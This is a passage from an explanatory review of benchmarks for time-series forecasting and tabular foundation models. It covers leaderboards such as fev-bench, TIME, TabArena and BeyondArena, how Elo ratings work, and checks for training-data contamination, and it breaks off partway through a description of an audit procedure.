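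Using the covariates raises Chronos-2's skill score from 40.9% to 47.0% on the 42 tasks where they vary over time. Forecasting related series together, which earlier benchmarks had emphasised, helps much less. It raises the model's score from 54.4% to 55.0% on 35 tasks with several target series.

The effect of covariates varies widely between tasks. In the tests reported in *t0*, giving the model the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output halved its loss on German electricity prices. Giving it a drugstore chain's planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut its loss on daily sales by 43%. But on 11 of the 30 tasks with covariates known in advance, the model did up to 15% worse with them. A business would need to test its own covariates before relying on them.

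The fev-bench results are also strong evidence that pretrained models forecast better than older methods. Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3%, compared with 32.2% for the best listed model trained separately on each dataset and 20.7% for a combination of statistical methods. It takes 0.8 seconds per 100 series, while the statistical combination takes 147 seconds. Giving every domain equal weight hardly changes the ranking.

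BOOM, which the monitoring company Datadog introduced in 2025, contains only observability data, the measurements engineers use to monitor running software. Its series lack covariates, and Shchur and colleagues include some of them in fev-bench. Results on BOOM are useful to a cloud operator but are weak evidence of how well a model forecasts retail or medical data. Datadog trains its Toto models on its internal monitoring data, which should help them forecast observability series.

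### Current leaders

In *t0*'s comparisons for September 2026, Google's TimesFM-3.0 came first on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and the 2026 benchmark TIME. The last two rows below give each model's probabilistic error as a share of the seasonal naive forecast's, so lower is better.

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 23 | 96 | 50 |
| Tasks | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Tasks with covariates | 0 | 46 | 0 |
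| TimesFM-3.0 | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.536 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 0.527 | 0.556 |

A month later, *Timestral* (2026), a report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, put its two largest models in the top two places on every metric of all three benchmarks. The two models have 209 million and 123 million parameters, while one of the Toto models they beat has 2.45 billion.

Timestral learns to forecast far ahead using separate placeholders for the values it must predict, so the real values stay available for later forecasts in the same training series. Several earlier models instead hide stretches of the history and predict across the gap, so the hidden values are also missing when the model makes later forecasts. Mistral pretrained the models on artificial series alone, then added real ones in a second stage.

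A rank can exaggerate differences between models. In the September GIFT-Eval table, second and ninth place are only 4% apart in CRPS. TimesFM-3.0 had a more consistent lead. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* sorts test series by eight structural features, and before Timestral appeared, TimesFM-3.0 came first on at least five of them in every set of tasks.

Most of the benchmark makers also develop forecasting models that compete on these benchmarks. Salesforce develops Moirai, Amazon develops Chronos, and Datadog develops Toto. Two people at Datadog also co-wrote TIME. This doesn't seem to have determined the results, since Google and Mistral run none of these benchmarks, and Moirai-2.0 ranks well below the top of GIFT-Eval.

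### TIME: new datasets and realistic horizons

Qiao and colleagues built TIME because they thought benchmarks were reusing the same old public data. Contamination is one reason to worry about this reuse. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count in which only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from every model's pretraining data. TIME has 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, drawn from government portals, companies and universities, open repositories and competitions. Some of the data is still old, including series on American commodity production in the early twentieth century.

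The team first checked by hand that each dataset had regular timestamps and a plausible forecasting use. A program then went through five steps:

1. It filled in missing timestamps and corrected misaligned ones.
2. It flagged series that were too short, had too many gaps or hardly varied.
3. It ran a statistical test for white noise, meaning a series whose past values don't help to predict later ones.
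4. It replaced extreme outliers with the preceding value, using a threshold loose enough to keep genuine spikes.
5. It flagged pairs of series that were nearly copies of each other.

People made the final decisions about which series to keep, with advice from a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For example, they might drop one of two series for car parks with nearly identical availability, but keep two economic indicators that move together, because that link is part of how an economy works.

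TIME's screening makes the benchmark cleaner than the data most firms have. One rule flags a series if its five most common values make up at least half the observations. This rule would flag a shop item that sells zero, one or two units on most days, although firms often need to forecast sales of slow-moving stock. Reviewers could overrule the flag, but TIME probably has little data of this kind.

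Horizons depend on what people would use the forecast for. For Singapore car parks, recorded every 15 minutes, they are four hours, a day and a week. A driver looking for a space needs the four-hour forecast, and a week is the shortest period that covers both working days and a weekend. The longest horizon for hourly wind data is also a week, because the weather is too chaotic for useful hourly forecasts beyond that. Monthly labour statistics have a single horizon of one year. Datasets with frequent readings generally have three horizons and the others have one, for a total of 98 tasks.

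Qiao and colleagues tested 12 time-series foundation models, without any further training on the datasets. The table gives the top four by MASE and, for comparison, the two oldest models, all as a share of the seasonal naive forecast's error:

| Model | Released | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 0.662 | 0.556 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | October 2025 | 0.669 | 0.567 |
| TiRex | May 2025 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
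| Toto | May 2025 | 0.698 | 0.584 |
| Moirai | June 2024 | 0.826 | 0.666 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | May 2024 | 0.788 | 0.689 |

All 12 models beat the seasonal naive forecast, and newer versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai beat older ones. This is good evidence of real progress because developers could not have tuned these models to the benchmark. Results for later models will be weaker evidence, since those models could be trained on the benchmark's data.

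### Which series count in TIME

TIME also groups series by pattern instead of by industry. A standard procedure splits each series into a trend, a repeating seasonal part and a remainder. From these parts and the original series, Qiao and colleagues compute seven features, such as the strength of the trend, how consistently the season repeats, and how noisy the series is overall. For each of six features, they sort the series into a high half and a low half. The seventh is a yes-or-no test of whether a series is stationary, which roughly means that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

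Seasonality separates the models most clearly. MASE ranges from 0.654 for the best model to 0.732 for the worst on series with weak seasonality, and from 0.565 to 0.846 on series with strong seasonality. A firm with noisy, irregular data therefore has less to gain from choosing the top model than a firm with a strong weekly cycle. Stationarity also affects the ranking, with Toto third on the series that fail the stationarity test and sixth on those that pass.

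TIME's overall ranking gives each task equal weight, but its results by pattern give equal weight to each of 6,625 series. According to TIME's list of datasets, about 4,700 of these series, or 70%, record processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The findings about seasonal series therefore largely reflect how models perform on cloud server data, rather than on seasonal series in general.

Weighting by task also skews the results, because 39 of the 98 tasks come from one Australian ocean-monitoring programme, which measures currents, temperature, salinity and water quality at different sites and intervals. The models' order depends on which weighting is used. By task, TiRex is clearly ahead of Moirai 2.0, at 0.683 to 0.703. When the two halves of the series split by any one feature are recombined, both models score about 0.65, with Moirai 2.0 very slightly ahead.

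### Why a flat forecast can score well

In one test window in TIME, TimesFM 2.5 missed every spike and still had a MASE of 0.662. Chronos-2's overall score is also 0.662, but that figure is an average of ratios to the naive forecast. Qiao and colleagues report that models often produce nearly constant forecasts for highly variable series, and that these forecasts can score competitively.

Suppose, for example, that a series is 0 on most days and jumps to 10 on a random tenth of them. A forecast of 0 every day has an average error of 1. Repeating the previous day's value has an average error of 1.8, because it misses both the start and the end of almost every spike. The flat forecast therefore has a MASE of about 0.56. A model that predicts every spike at its full height but one day late does no better than the naive forecast, even though a manager might find its warnings more useful than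 the flat forecast.

If the spikes are random, the flat line is the best single-number forecast under this score, but if they follow a pattern, the model has missed it. The score alone doesn't show which is true, so TIME's leaderboard lets users view the forecasts as charts. Forecasts of the upper quantiles would also help, since a good 0.95 quantile forecast would be 10 in this example, indicating that spikes occur.

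### Irregular measurements on a regular grid

All these benchmarks assume evenly spaced readings, but much scientific and medical data is irregular. A hospital monitor may record a patient's heart rate every second, while blood tests arrive twice a day at varying hours. Fitting both into an hourly table means averaging the heart rate and either leaving most blood-test cells empty or copying old results forward, and the exact times are lost either way. TIME, for example, includes factory-machine readings that its makers converted from irregular intervals to hourly values.

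ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues report in *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data* that this preprocessing causes large losses in accuracy, that the losses differ between model designs, and that conventional benchmarks can't detect them. If so, the best model on gridded data may not be the best one for a laboratory. They propose a benchmark of nuclear-fusion, healthcare and climate data that keeps every reading and its original timestamp, and define four tasks for it.

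Tests with missing data suggest that some model designs handle gaps better than others. *t0* reports results on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks with half of the past readings deleted at random. CRPS rose by 31% for the paper's own model and 32% for TiRex, but only 18% for Chronos-2. Scattered gaps reduced accuracy more than continuous gaps of the same total length, because they affected every block of readings that the models process together. However, deleting points from a regular series is a milder test than using series with irregular timing.

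Some models do not need readings on a regular time grid. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) describes a model that takes each reading with its timestamp and can estimate the value at any other time, so it can both fill gaps and forecast. Its skill score on fev-bench is 43.1%, about four points below that of Chronos-2, so this flexibility somewhat reduces accuracy on regular data.

### Tabular models as forecasters

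Software prepares a series for forecasting with a tabular model by turning it into a table with one row per time step. *Time series forecasting with tabular foundation models* explains that the software adds a column that counts the steps and others that encode the calendar. The calendar columns use sine and cosine values so that 31 December and 1 January have similar values. Promotions, prices or weather become further columns.

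Prior Labs reports that its general tabular model, TabPFN-3.5, came sixth among 29 methods on fev-bench despite having no training specific to time series. The five methods ahead of it were TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

Much of this kind of model's success comes from covariates. On the fev-bench tasks with covariates that vary over time, the older TabPFN-TS had a skill score of 42.5% with them and 34.1% without. The score without covariates is lower than the 35.9% of Chronos-Bolt, a 2024 model that ignores them. With covariates, TabPFN-TS beats specialised time-series models that can't use them, but not Chronos-2, which can and scored 47.0%. *Time series forecasting with tabular foundation models* makes the broader claim that TabPFN-TS beats specialised time-series models when covariates are available.

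The main weakness of a tabular model is that it learns the order of its rows only from the added columns. If sales have grown steadily for 14 days, the model must predict row 15 from a step count higher than any in the earlier rows. *The Arrow of Time* attributes fundamental failures of tabular forecasters to this lack of a built-in representation of time and proposes targeted changes. Le Naour and colleagues similarly criticize the hand-made calendar columns.

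TabPFN-TS is also slow, taking 109 seconds per 100 series on fev-bench, more than 100 times as long as Chronos-2. TabPFN-3.5 is 2.4 times as fast as the previous forecasting version, but a retailer with a million products would still notice the extra time compared with Chronos-2. The extra time hardly matters for a few important series with informative covariates.

### Language models and agents on the leaderboards

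The main published comparisons include no general-purpose language models. There are none among the 12 models in TIME's paper, the 21 in fev-bench's, or those that *t0* ranks on the three benchmarks. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on GIFT-Eval series, giving them only the past values. Both did worse than all four specialised models, even on test windows chosen because specialised models found them hard.

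Agents appear on the public leaderboards alongside combinations of models and models with extra training. *t0* leaves them out of its rankings because they generally rely on pretrained forecasters. This rule makes sense for comparing forecasters, but a company choosing a complete system would want the agents included.

If an agent can call Chronos-2, TimesFM and Toto, a plain average of their forecasts might do as well as the agent. A fair test would compare the agent with that average and with the single model that did best on earlier data. It would also report how much computing each one uses, since an agent that gains 1% in accuracy may need far more than one forecasting model.

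An archived leaderboard is most useful for making a shortlist of forecasting models. It gives good grounds for trying a recent pretrained model before an older method, and its results by task can point to models that suit similar data. Gaps of a few percent between leading models matter less than how those models perform on the user's own past data. Archived tests also leave open the possibility that a model saw the answers in training, which a test on future values can rule out after weeks or months of waiting.

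## How tabular benchmarks rank models

Forecasting leaderboards mostly divide each model's error by that of a naive forecast, then average the ratios. The main leaderboards for tables instead use Elo ratings, which count wins but ignore their margins. The usual reference point is TabArena, which researchers from Amazon, Prior Labs and several universities launched in June 2025.

### From 1,053 datasets to 51

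Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) pooled the datasets from 13 earlier benchmark studies for *TabArena* and got 1,053 with different names. Two of the team then reviewed them by hand, excluding a dataset as soon as they found a clear fault, and kept 51.

Many of the rejected datasets were alternative versions of others. Of these 254 versions, 118 came from one set of physics equations and 62 from one family of artificial functions. Other rejected datasets were not originally tables, including at least 16 sets of handwritten digits or letters. Some, such as survey data, were never meant for prediction. Licences ruled out several good datasets from the competition site Kaggle.

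The team also required at least 500 training rows, which removed many old teaching examples. Of the 142 undersized datasets with a known date, only four appeared after 2010.

The final criterion required that a random split suit the original task. Of the 119 datasets that met every other criterion, 68 failed this one because they needed a split by time or by group. Earlier benchmarks often split such data at random, so some of their rankings are based on tests that were too easy.

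The 51 datasets range from 748 to 150,000 rows and cover topics such as credit defaults, customer churn, phishing websites and concrete strength. In 38 of them the target is a category (classification), and in 13 it is a number (regression). The selection depends on judgement, so the team published its notes on each dataset. A later review for *Beyond IID* dropped two datasets, one because every model predicted it perfectly and the other on ethical grounds.

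### Splits, tuning and ensembling

TabArena tests every method on the same splits. It divides a table into three parts and uses each part once as the test set while the method trains on the other two. It repeats this with new random divisions, ten times for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. Each method therefore gets 30 test results on a small table and nine on a large one.

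Most methods enter three times. The default entry uses standard settings. For the tuned entry, TabArena tries 200 more random combinations of settings and keeps the one that does best on validation data taken from the training rows. The ensembled entry blends the predictions of several combinations, with weights also chosen on the validation data. The Elo ratings from the launch show how much this matters:

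| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |

CatBoost is the best of the four in the first two columns and the worst in the third, so trees win if the comparison stops at tuning, but neural networks win if it includes ensembling. The extra accuracy also takes much more computing time. Per 1,000 rows, the ensembled RealMLP took about 6,600 seconds to train and 10 to predict, while CatBoost with default settings took 7 seconds to train and less than a tenth of a second to predict.

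The TabArena launch study trained about 25 million models, which took roughly 15 years of computing time. Erickson and colleagues published the stored predictions, so the maker of a new model only has to run that model. They call TabArena a "living" benchmark because maintainers correct its datasets, add models and number its versions. Version 0.1, the launch version, had 44 entries from 16 models. Later additions, listed in the public leaderboard's change log, include SAP's open model, sap-rpt-1-oss.

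### What an Elo lead means

Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of contests that the higher-rated model wins:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the power is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, and A should win 1 / 1.562 = 64% of comparisons. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The software looks for the set of ratings that best reproduces all the observed wins and losses, then shifts them so that a random forest with default settings scores exactly 1000. (A random forest is an older method that averages many decision trees.)

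The ratings have a margin of error of about 25 points either way because they depend on which datasets are in the collection. At launch, RealMLP's 17-point lead over TabM was within that margin.

A model's rating, like its win rate on a forecasting board, depends on the other entrants. If A and B are the only models on a board and A beats B on six of ten datasets, A leads by 70 points. Suppose a third model, C, then joins, beating A on seven datasets but losing to B on seven. Over all its contests, A has now won 9 of 20, B 11 and C 10, so B is first and A last, although no prediction by A or B has changed. Real rankings rarely reverse this completely, but adding a family of similar models can raise the ratings of models that beat it and lower the ratings of those that lose to it.

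For the same reason, ratings from different boards are not comparable. BeyondArena sets default XGBoost at 1,000 points, whereas it had 1,229 on TabArena at launch. At the end of October 2026, the foundation model TabICLv2 had 1,561 points on TabArena and 1,170 on BeyondArena. Much of that apparent drop comes from the different reference point.

Elo also doesn't measure the size of the error, so TabArena reports "improvability" as well, the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's. At the launch, the ensembled LightGBM won more often than the ensembled CatBoost and was 43 Elo points ahead, but CatBoost was closer to the best result on average, with an improvability of 7.6% against LightGBM's 8.3%.

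A small improvement can raise a model's rating by many points if it is consistent. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) ran Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 in 96 configurations and blended a selection of them. This reduced its error by 2.4% and raised its rating by 67 points, enough to beat the unmodified model about 60% of the time. Combining the blend with a light retraining on each table increased the gain to 93 points and took 253 GPU-hours for the whole benchmark. The retraining alone gained 26 points and took 6.6 GPU-hours. Whether 2.4% less error is worth the extra computing depends on the consequences of a mistake, which the rating doesn't measure.

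### How a TabPFN-type model predicts

The models now at the top of these leaderboards learn mostly from artificial tables. In each table, the training software hides the target in some rows, the network predicts the hidden values from the labelled rows, and the software adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Bairong, describes the training schedule of TabICLv2, on which Bairong built its own model. The schedule has 550,000 steps with 64 tables each, or about 35 million tables. The network will be tested on other tables, so memorising these would be useless.

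*TabICLv2* (2026) writes the result as q(y | x, D), a probability distribution for the missing value y, given the row's other columns x and the labelled table D. The best possible forecast of this kind considers every process that could have generated the labelled rows. It weights each process by how plausible it was to begin with and how well it explains those rows, then averages their predictions:

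p(y | x, D) = sum over processes of p(y | x, process) × p(process | D)

This is Bayesian prediction, and the table generator supplies the initial plausibilities. Computing the sum for a real table would be infeasible, but training pushes the network towards an approximation of its result. A well-trained model should give a cautious probability when it has only five labelled customers, because many processes remain plausible, whereas few remain plausible with 5,000.

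The quality of the generator therefore limits the quality of the model. Cheng and colleagues gave their generator a wider range of functions and more realistic category frequencies, and stopped it from distorting numerical targets after generating them. These changes alone raised the model's regression rating by 228 points.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the last step of classification as a soft form of nearest-neighbour search. The network weights each labelled row by its relevance to the new row, and the weights add up to 1. For customer 106 in the shop's table, it might put 0.45 on customer 101, 0.30 on customer 104 and a total of 0.25 on the other three. Only customers 101 and 104 left, so the predicted probability that customer 106 will leave is 75%. The model averages several such sets of weights. By default, it also repeats the calculation on eight variants of the table,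 with columns reordered or rescaled, and averages the results.

Prior Labs reports that, beyond about 128,000 labelled rows, the time needed to pass them through the network grows with the square of their number. The software can store the processed rows, and scoring a new customer then takes well under a second.

### Who leads, and on what terms

In May 2026 Prior Labs reported that a single pass of TabPFN-3 outperformed every other model on TabArena, including tuned and ensembled ones. As of 31 October, Cheng and colleagues counted 99 methods on the leaderboard. Their own TabAbax ranked 11th with 1,676 points, and TabPFN-3 ranked below it with 1,626, having lost the lead within six months.

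The main contenders in autumn 2026 each had some basis for a claim:

| Model | Maker | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Prior Labs | 14 September | First of 89 methods on TabArena |
| TabFM+ | Google | 14 September | Strongest rival foundation model on TabArena |
| Kumo | NVIDIA | 31 October | Among the leaders on BeyondArena's regression tasks |
| Mitra-v2 | Amazon | 10 November | First among single models on TabArena |

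The first two results come from Prior Labs' report on TabPFN-3.5, and the third comes from Cheng and colleagues. The last is a claim Kong (2026) makes for Amazon in *Mitra-v2*.

The claims conflict partly because of when they were made. Tao, Mah and colleagues (2026) also claimed state-of-the-art results, in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, in September, the same month as Prior Labs. Prior Labs' introduction does not mention Mitra-v2 among the competing models. Each developer compares its model with the competitors available at the time, so the comparison becomes incomplete when the next model is released.

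The phrase "single models" excludes systems such as AutoGluon, which trains many kinds of model for hours and combines them. Some foundation models now have a slower mode that uses extra computation on each table, as TabPFN-3.5-Thinking does, and it is debatable whether that mode should be ranked against a model that makes one quick prediction. Prior Labs says that the ordinary TabPFN-3.5 beats AutoGluon's strongest setting by 130 points in a fifth of the time, and beats Google's TabFM by 84 points in a tenth of the time.

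Makers can also choose a favourable subset. TabAbax is 11th overall but seventh on regression. Its 21-point lead over TabFM on regression means very little, because that subset has only 13 datasets. At TabArena's launch, the older TabPFNv2 was far ahead on the 33 datasets small enough for it. It was 11th on the full board because TabArena used a default random forest's results for the other 18. It still came first on 11 datasets, more than any other method.

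Despite these disputes, the rankings show a clear shift towards foundation models. In September, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a foundation model with default settings or an automated system like AutoGluon. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking won 96% of its comparisons with RealMLP, the best model trained separately on each table, but only 57% of those with TabFM+. The order of the two leading foundation models is therefore little help in choosing between them, but a firm that uses only older methods on tables like TabArena's has good reason to try a foundation model.

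Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies that sell models. An article in Machine Learning Times describes an independent run in which an openly available foundation model with 28 million parameters beat tuned XGBoost.

### BeyondArena: time, groups and a million rows

TabArena v0.1 covers the kind of data on which foundation models were already strong. Purucker and colleagues built BeyondArena to test these models on harder data. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, which have between 100 and one million training rows and up to about 22,000 columns. Some have text columns, and others have categorical columns with more than 50 possible values.

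The collection includes temporal tasks, like Bob's fraud prevention, and grouped tasks, like predicting for a shop's new branch. In some grouped tasks, all rows of a group share a label, as when a bank uses a customer's transactions to decide whether the customer is a fraudster. In others, each row has its own label, as with patients in a new hospital.

The team compared three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight other methods: a linear model, two kinds of forest, three kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. The foundation models predicted with their weights unchanged. The other methods could be tuned and ensembled, but with only 25 combinations of settings instead of TabArena's 200. The study cost about $50,000 in computing.

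The June 2026 version of *Beyond IID* concluded that foundation models excel on tiny to medium-sized IID data, while trees and conventional neural networks "still dominate on non-IID, large, and high-dimensional datasets". This describes the averages accurately but explains them less well, because the categories overlap. More than 100,000 training rows are found in 57% of the temporal datasets, compared with 8% of the rest. The high-dimensional datasets, which have more than 100 columns, show a similar imbalance, at 35% against 4%. A model that struggles with large tables will therefore seem to struggle with temporal and high-dimensional ones too.

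The revised version from November separates these effects and reaches a narrower, better-supported conclusion than the June version. It adds TabPFN-3 and uses a regression on all the dataset properties at once. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and using grouped splits significantly worsened the rank of the best foundation model. Foundation models were competitive on temporal and high-dimensional data with up to 100,000 training rows.

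Missing results alone do not explain the weakness on large tables. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on the largest datasets and received a random forest's results there, which counts against them. But TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 ran on all 22 datasets above 100,000 rows and still fell far behind.

The result for grouped data is less certain. Where each row has its own label, BeyondArena deletes the column that names the group, such as the hospital, so that models don't learn facts about particular groups. With the column left in, TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original (1 means an identical order). Part of TabPFN-2.6's deficit therefore came from how the benchmark prepared the data.

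Counting datasets is more informative than the average rating. Foundation models were significantly better than all other methods on half of the 142 datasets, and at least one of them matched the best other method on another 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets (about 30%).

Four of the authors work for Prior Labs, and two of them helped develop the TabPFN models in the study. Their main finding is unfavourable to the company's models, and they publish the data and code, so the conflict of interest is not a strong reason to doubt the finding.

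Later models have reduced the deficit. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 came first on BeyondArena's core, a smaller set of splits that approximately preserves the full ranking for each dataset. It also led or tied for the lead in every category of tables with up to 100,000 rows. With larger tables included, tuned and ensembled neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large data, though by less than before. On grouped tasks where each row has its own label, Prior Labs let its models see the group column, which departs from BeyondArena's procedure. Some of the improvement on grouped data may therefore come from that column and not from the new model.

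As of December 2026, the best-established weakness of tabular foundation models is handling large datasets. They may also be weak at predicting for unseen groups. The evidence no longer supports the broader claim that they fail on data ordered in time or on tables with many columns.

### TALENT, text columns and linked tables

TALENT takes the opposite approach to TabArena, with 300 datasets, only 39 of which meet TabArena's criteria, and a single train-test split for each. Using more datasets reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for duplicates or for random splits of data that should be split by time. TALENT also scores classification by accuracy, the share of correct answers. If 5% of customers leave, a model that predicts "stays" for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies none of the customers who leave. Still, TALENT's results broadly agree with TabArena's. TabPFN-3.5 came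 first of 37 methods on TALENT and beat CatBoost on 91% of splits.

Despite strict selection, TabArena still includes a German credit dataset from 1994. Lenders today have far more data on each applicant, much of it as text or in other tables.

Free text was rare in the older collections, though firms' tables often contain product names, addresses and notes. A benchmark has to turn text into numbers before most tabular models can use it, and the method affects the score. BeyondArena uses a language model to summarise each text as 32 numbers. For short entries, this worked better than counting words, but word counts usually gave better predictions when entries averaged more than 50 characters. STRABLE, a benchmark of 108 tables with text, also got its best results from word counts. MulTaBench has 20 datasets that pair tables with images and 20 that pair them with free text.

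Prior Labs reports that its models rank first on seven benchmarks, including these two. On these two, it compared them with the results in the original papers, so the comparison leaves out models released since then. This makes the claim weaker than the one about TabArena, where the comparison included the leading rivals.

TabArena also leaves out linked tables, which is a bigger omission. The shop's customer table has a column "Orders last quarter", but a real shop would store each order in one table, each complaint in another, and the customers in a third. Somebody has to decide to count orders over a quarter rather than a month before a test like TabArena's can begin. BeyondArena leaves out linked tables too.

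Relational models do some of this work. According to NVIDIA's *Kumo Relational Foundation Model (NIM)*, the user supplies labelled rows, the related tables and the links between them, and the model predicts without further training. RelArena-α compares such systems on 21 tasks. Prior Labs reports that its own relational system ranked first of 12 and won 57% of comparisons with the best rival foundation model. This is early evidence because it covers so few tasks and methods.

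### Choosing a model from the rankings

For a table with a few thousand rows and no time or group structure, the leaderboards support trying a recent foundation model first, since it needs no tuning and will probably beat boosted trees. For millions of rows, tuned trees and neural networks are equally worth trying. Both leaderboards exclude very small tables, on which language models may do best, because TabArena requires at least 500 training rows and BeyondArena at least 100.

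*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) used TabArena's results to test whether a table's properties can predict which model will do best on it. The study covered hundreds of properties, such as the share of missing values and the correlations between columns. No property reliably distinguished the tables on which neural networks beat trees. One was associated with the advantage of foundation models, but using it to choose a model for a new table did no better than always choosing the usual winner.

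Herre and colleagues did find a rule for one pair of foundation models. TabICLv2 tends to do better when columns largely repeat each other's information, and TabPFN-2.6 tends to do better when the columns are more independent. They warn that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal other patterns. Their result doesn't contradict BeyondArena's findings about size and groups, because TabArena has hardly any very large tables and no grouped tasks.

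For yes-or-no targets, both boards measure how often a model gives a random positive case, such as a customer who left, a higher score than a random negative one. They don't measure whether the probabilities are accurate, so a model could double every probability without changing its score. That is fine for a shop that wants to call its ten riskiest customers, but a bank that sets interest rates needs accurate probabilities. BeyondArena does score the probabilities on targets with more than two classes, and a simple correction after training would have improved most models there.

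The compute needed for prediction can also reverse the choice of model. Foundation models save hours of tuning, but BeyondArena found that they need a lot of compute for each prediction. A hospital that scores fifty patients a day would hardly notice, while a payment company that scores thousands of transactions a second might prefer CatBoost even if it is slightly less accurate.

Finally, TabArena tests models on tables that it leaves largely unchanged. Analysts often improve accuracy by adding columns, such as a customer's debt-to-income ratio, and some agents now try this too. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that such work could change the ranking. As with forecasting, a firm should therefore use the leaderboard to make a shortlist, include at least one boosted-tree method, and test the candidates on its own prepared data.

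## Checking for memorised data and forecasting the real future

A model's training data may include the answers to an archived test, and no scoring rule can correct for that. Some researchers therefore check the model for signs that it was trained on the test data. Others score it only on data that appeared after its training ended or, more strictly, after it made its forecast.

### Reciting public tables

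A public table usually circulates as a CSV file, which is plain text with one row per line and commas between the values. Language models train on text, so they can memorise such a file like any other document. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, checked for this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, with four tests:

- **Header:** the model sees the first rows of the file and has to write the next ones.
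- **Row completion:** it sees consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to write the row that follows.
- **Feature completion:** it sees one row without a nearly unique value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and has to fill it in.
- **First token:** it has to write only the first token of the next row, and the researchers compare its accuracy with always guessing the commonest one.

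A model that knows roughly how old ship passengers are can write a plausible row, but it can't repeatedly reproduce exact rows without having seen them. Doing so is therefore near-proof of memorisation. A model that fails this test may still have memorised the data, because the prompt may not bring out what it has stored.

Both models passed the header test on all six tables that had been freely available online before 2021. GPT-4 could also complete random rows from the tables of Titanic passengers, diabetes patients, wines and iris flowers. The models could reproduce only the opening rows of the other two, Adult (personal incomes) and California Housing. These rows often appear in published notebooks. Neither model passed any of the tests on five newer or restricted tables.

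To see whether memorisation raised scores, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 labelled rows and asked for the label of another. They presented each table in four versions that left the prediction problem almost unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy on one memorised and one new table shows the effect:

| Version of the table | Titanic (memorised) | ACS Income (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 78% |
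| Irrelevant digits changed, names disguised | 82% | 78% |
| Columns renamed, numbers rounded | 80% | 77% |
| Numbers rescaled, column names removed | 65% | 57% |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 79% on the Titanic dataset. GPT-4's apparent lead over it fell from 17 points to 3 when the digits and names were changed. The drop in the last row has a different cause, which is that without column names a model can't apply what it learned in training about ships or incomes.

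Titanic was the extreme case. On Adult, where GPT-4 had memorised only the opening rows, changing the digits did not reduce its performance. Such changes lowered performance by an average of 6 points on the memorised tables, with no comparable drop on the new ones. In the original format, GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five memorised tables and on none of the five new ones.

A smaller experiment with financial series gave an even sharper contrast. The models saw 20 days of values and forecast the next day's value. GPT-4's typical error on the NASDAQ index was 0.07% in 2020 and 1.30% in 2022, after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. Calm markets can't explain the small error in 2020, because the pandemic crash happened that year.

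These models are now old, but researchers have been slow to adopt the checks. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), five papers on language models for tables all used public datasets without testing for contamination. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) did run Bordt's software and found that GPT-4o reproduced the column names of a heart-disease table and wrote realistic rows for it.

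The recitation tests also miss a lot. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), every model tested scored near zero on reconstructing Adult and Titanic, two of the most widely copied tables on the web. On Iris, one Qwen model completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and one Llama model completed 5. The tests have no threshold for deciding whether 5 correct rows are enough to call the table contaminated.

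A model can also benefit from having seen a table without memorising its rows. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguished knowing facts about a table, learning its statistical patterns, and memorising its records. GPT-3.5 could generate California Housing rows with correlations close to those in the real data, but it couldn't recite random rows from the dataset. A recitation test would miss this learning, and so might a probe that leaves one class out of the prompt's examples and checks whether the model still names it.

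### Auditing a forecasting model

Time-series foundation models need a different audit, because a series can reappear in a rescaled or resampled form that an exact comparison would miss. An unusually low error may indicate memorisation, but it may also mean that the series is easy to forecast. For example, a model that has never seen a record of daylight hours in Oslo should still forecast it very well, because the curve is smooth and repeats every year.

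Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, look at how a model learns instead of how well it predicts. Their idea is that a model which has already trained on a dataset should need only small changes to fit it again. The audit has five steps:

1. Train the suspect model briefly on the dataset, and record how far its error falls and how far its weights move.
2. Divide the relative fall in error by the movement. If the error falls by 20% while the weights move 0.5 units, the efficiency is 0.4; if they move 2 units, it is 0.1.
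3. Repeat this with four reference forecasters that have had no pretraining on time series: two small untrained networks, a set of statistical methods, and a model pretrained on photographs.
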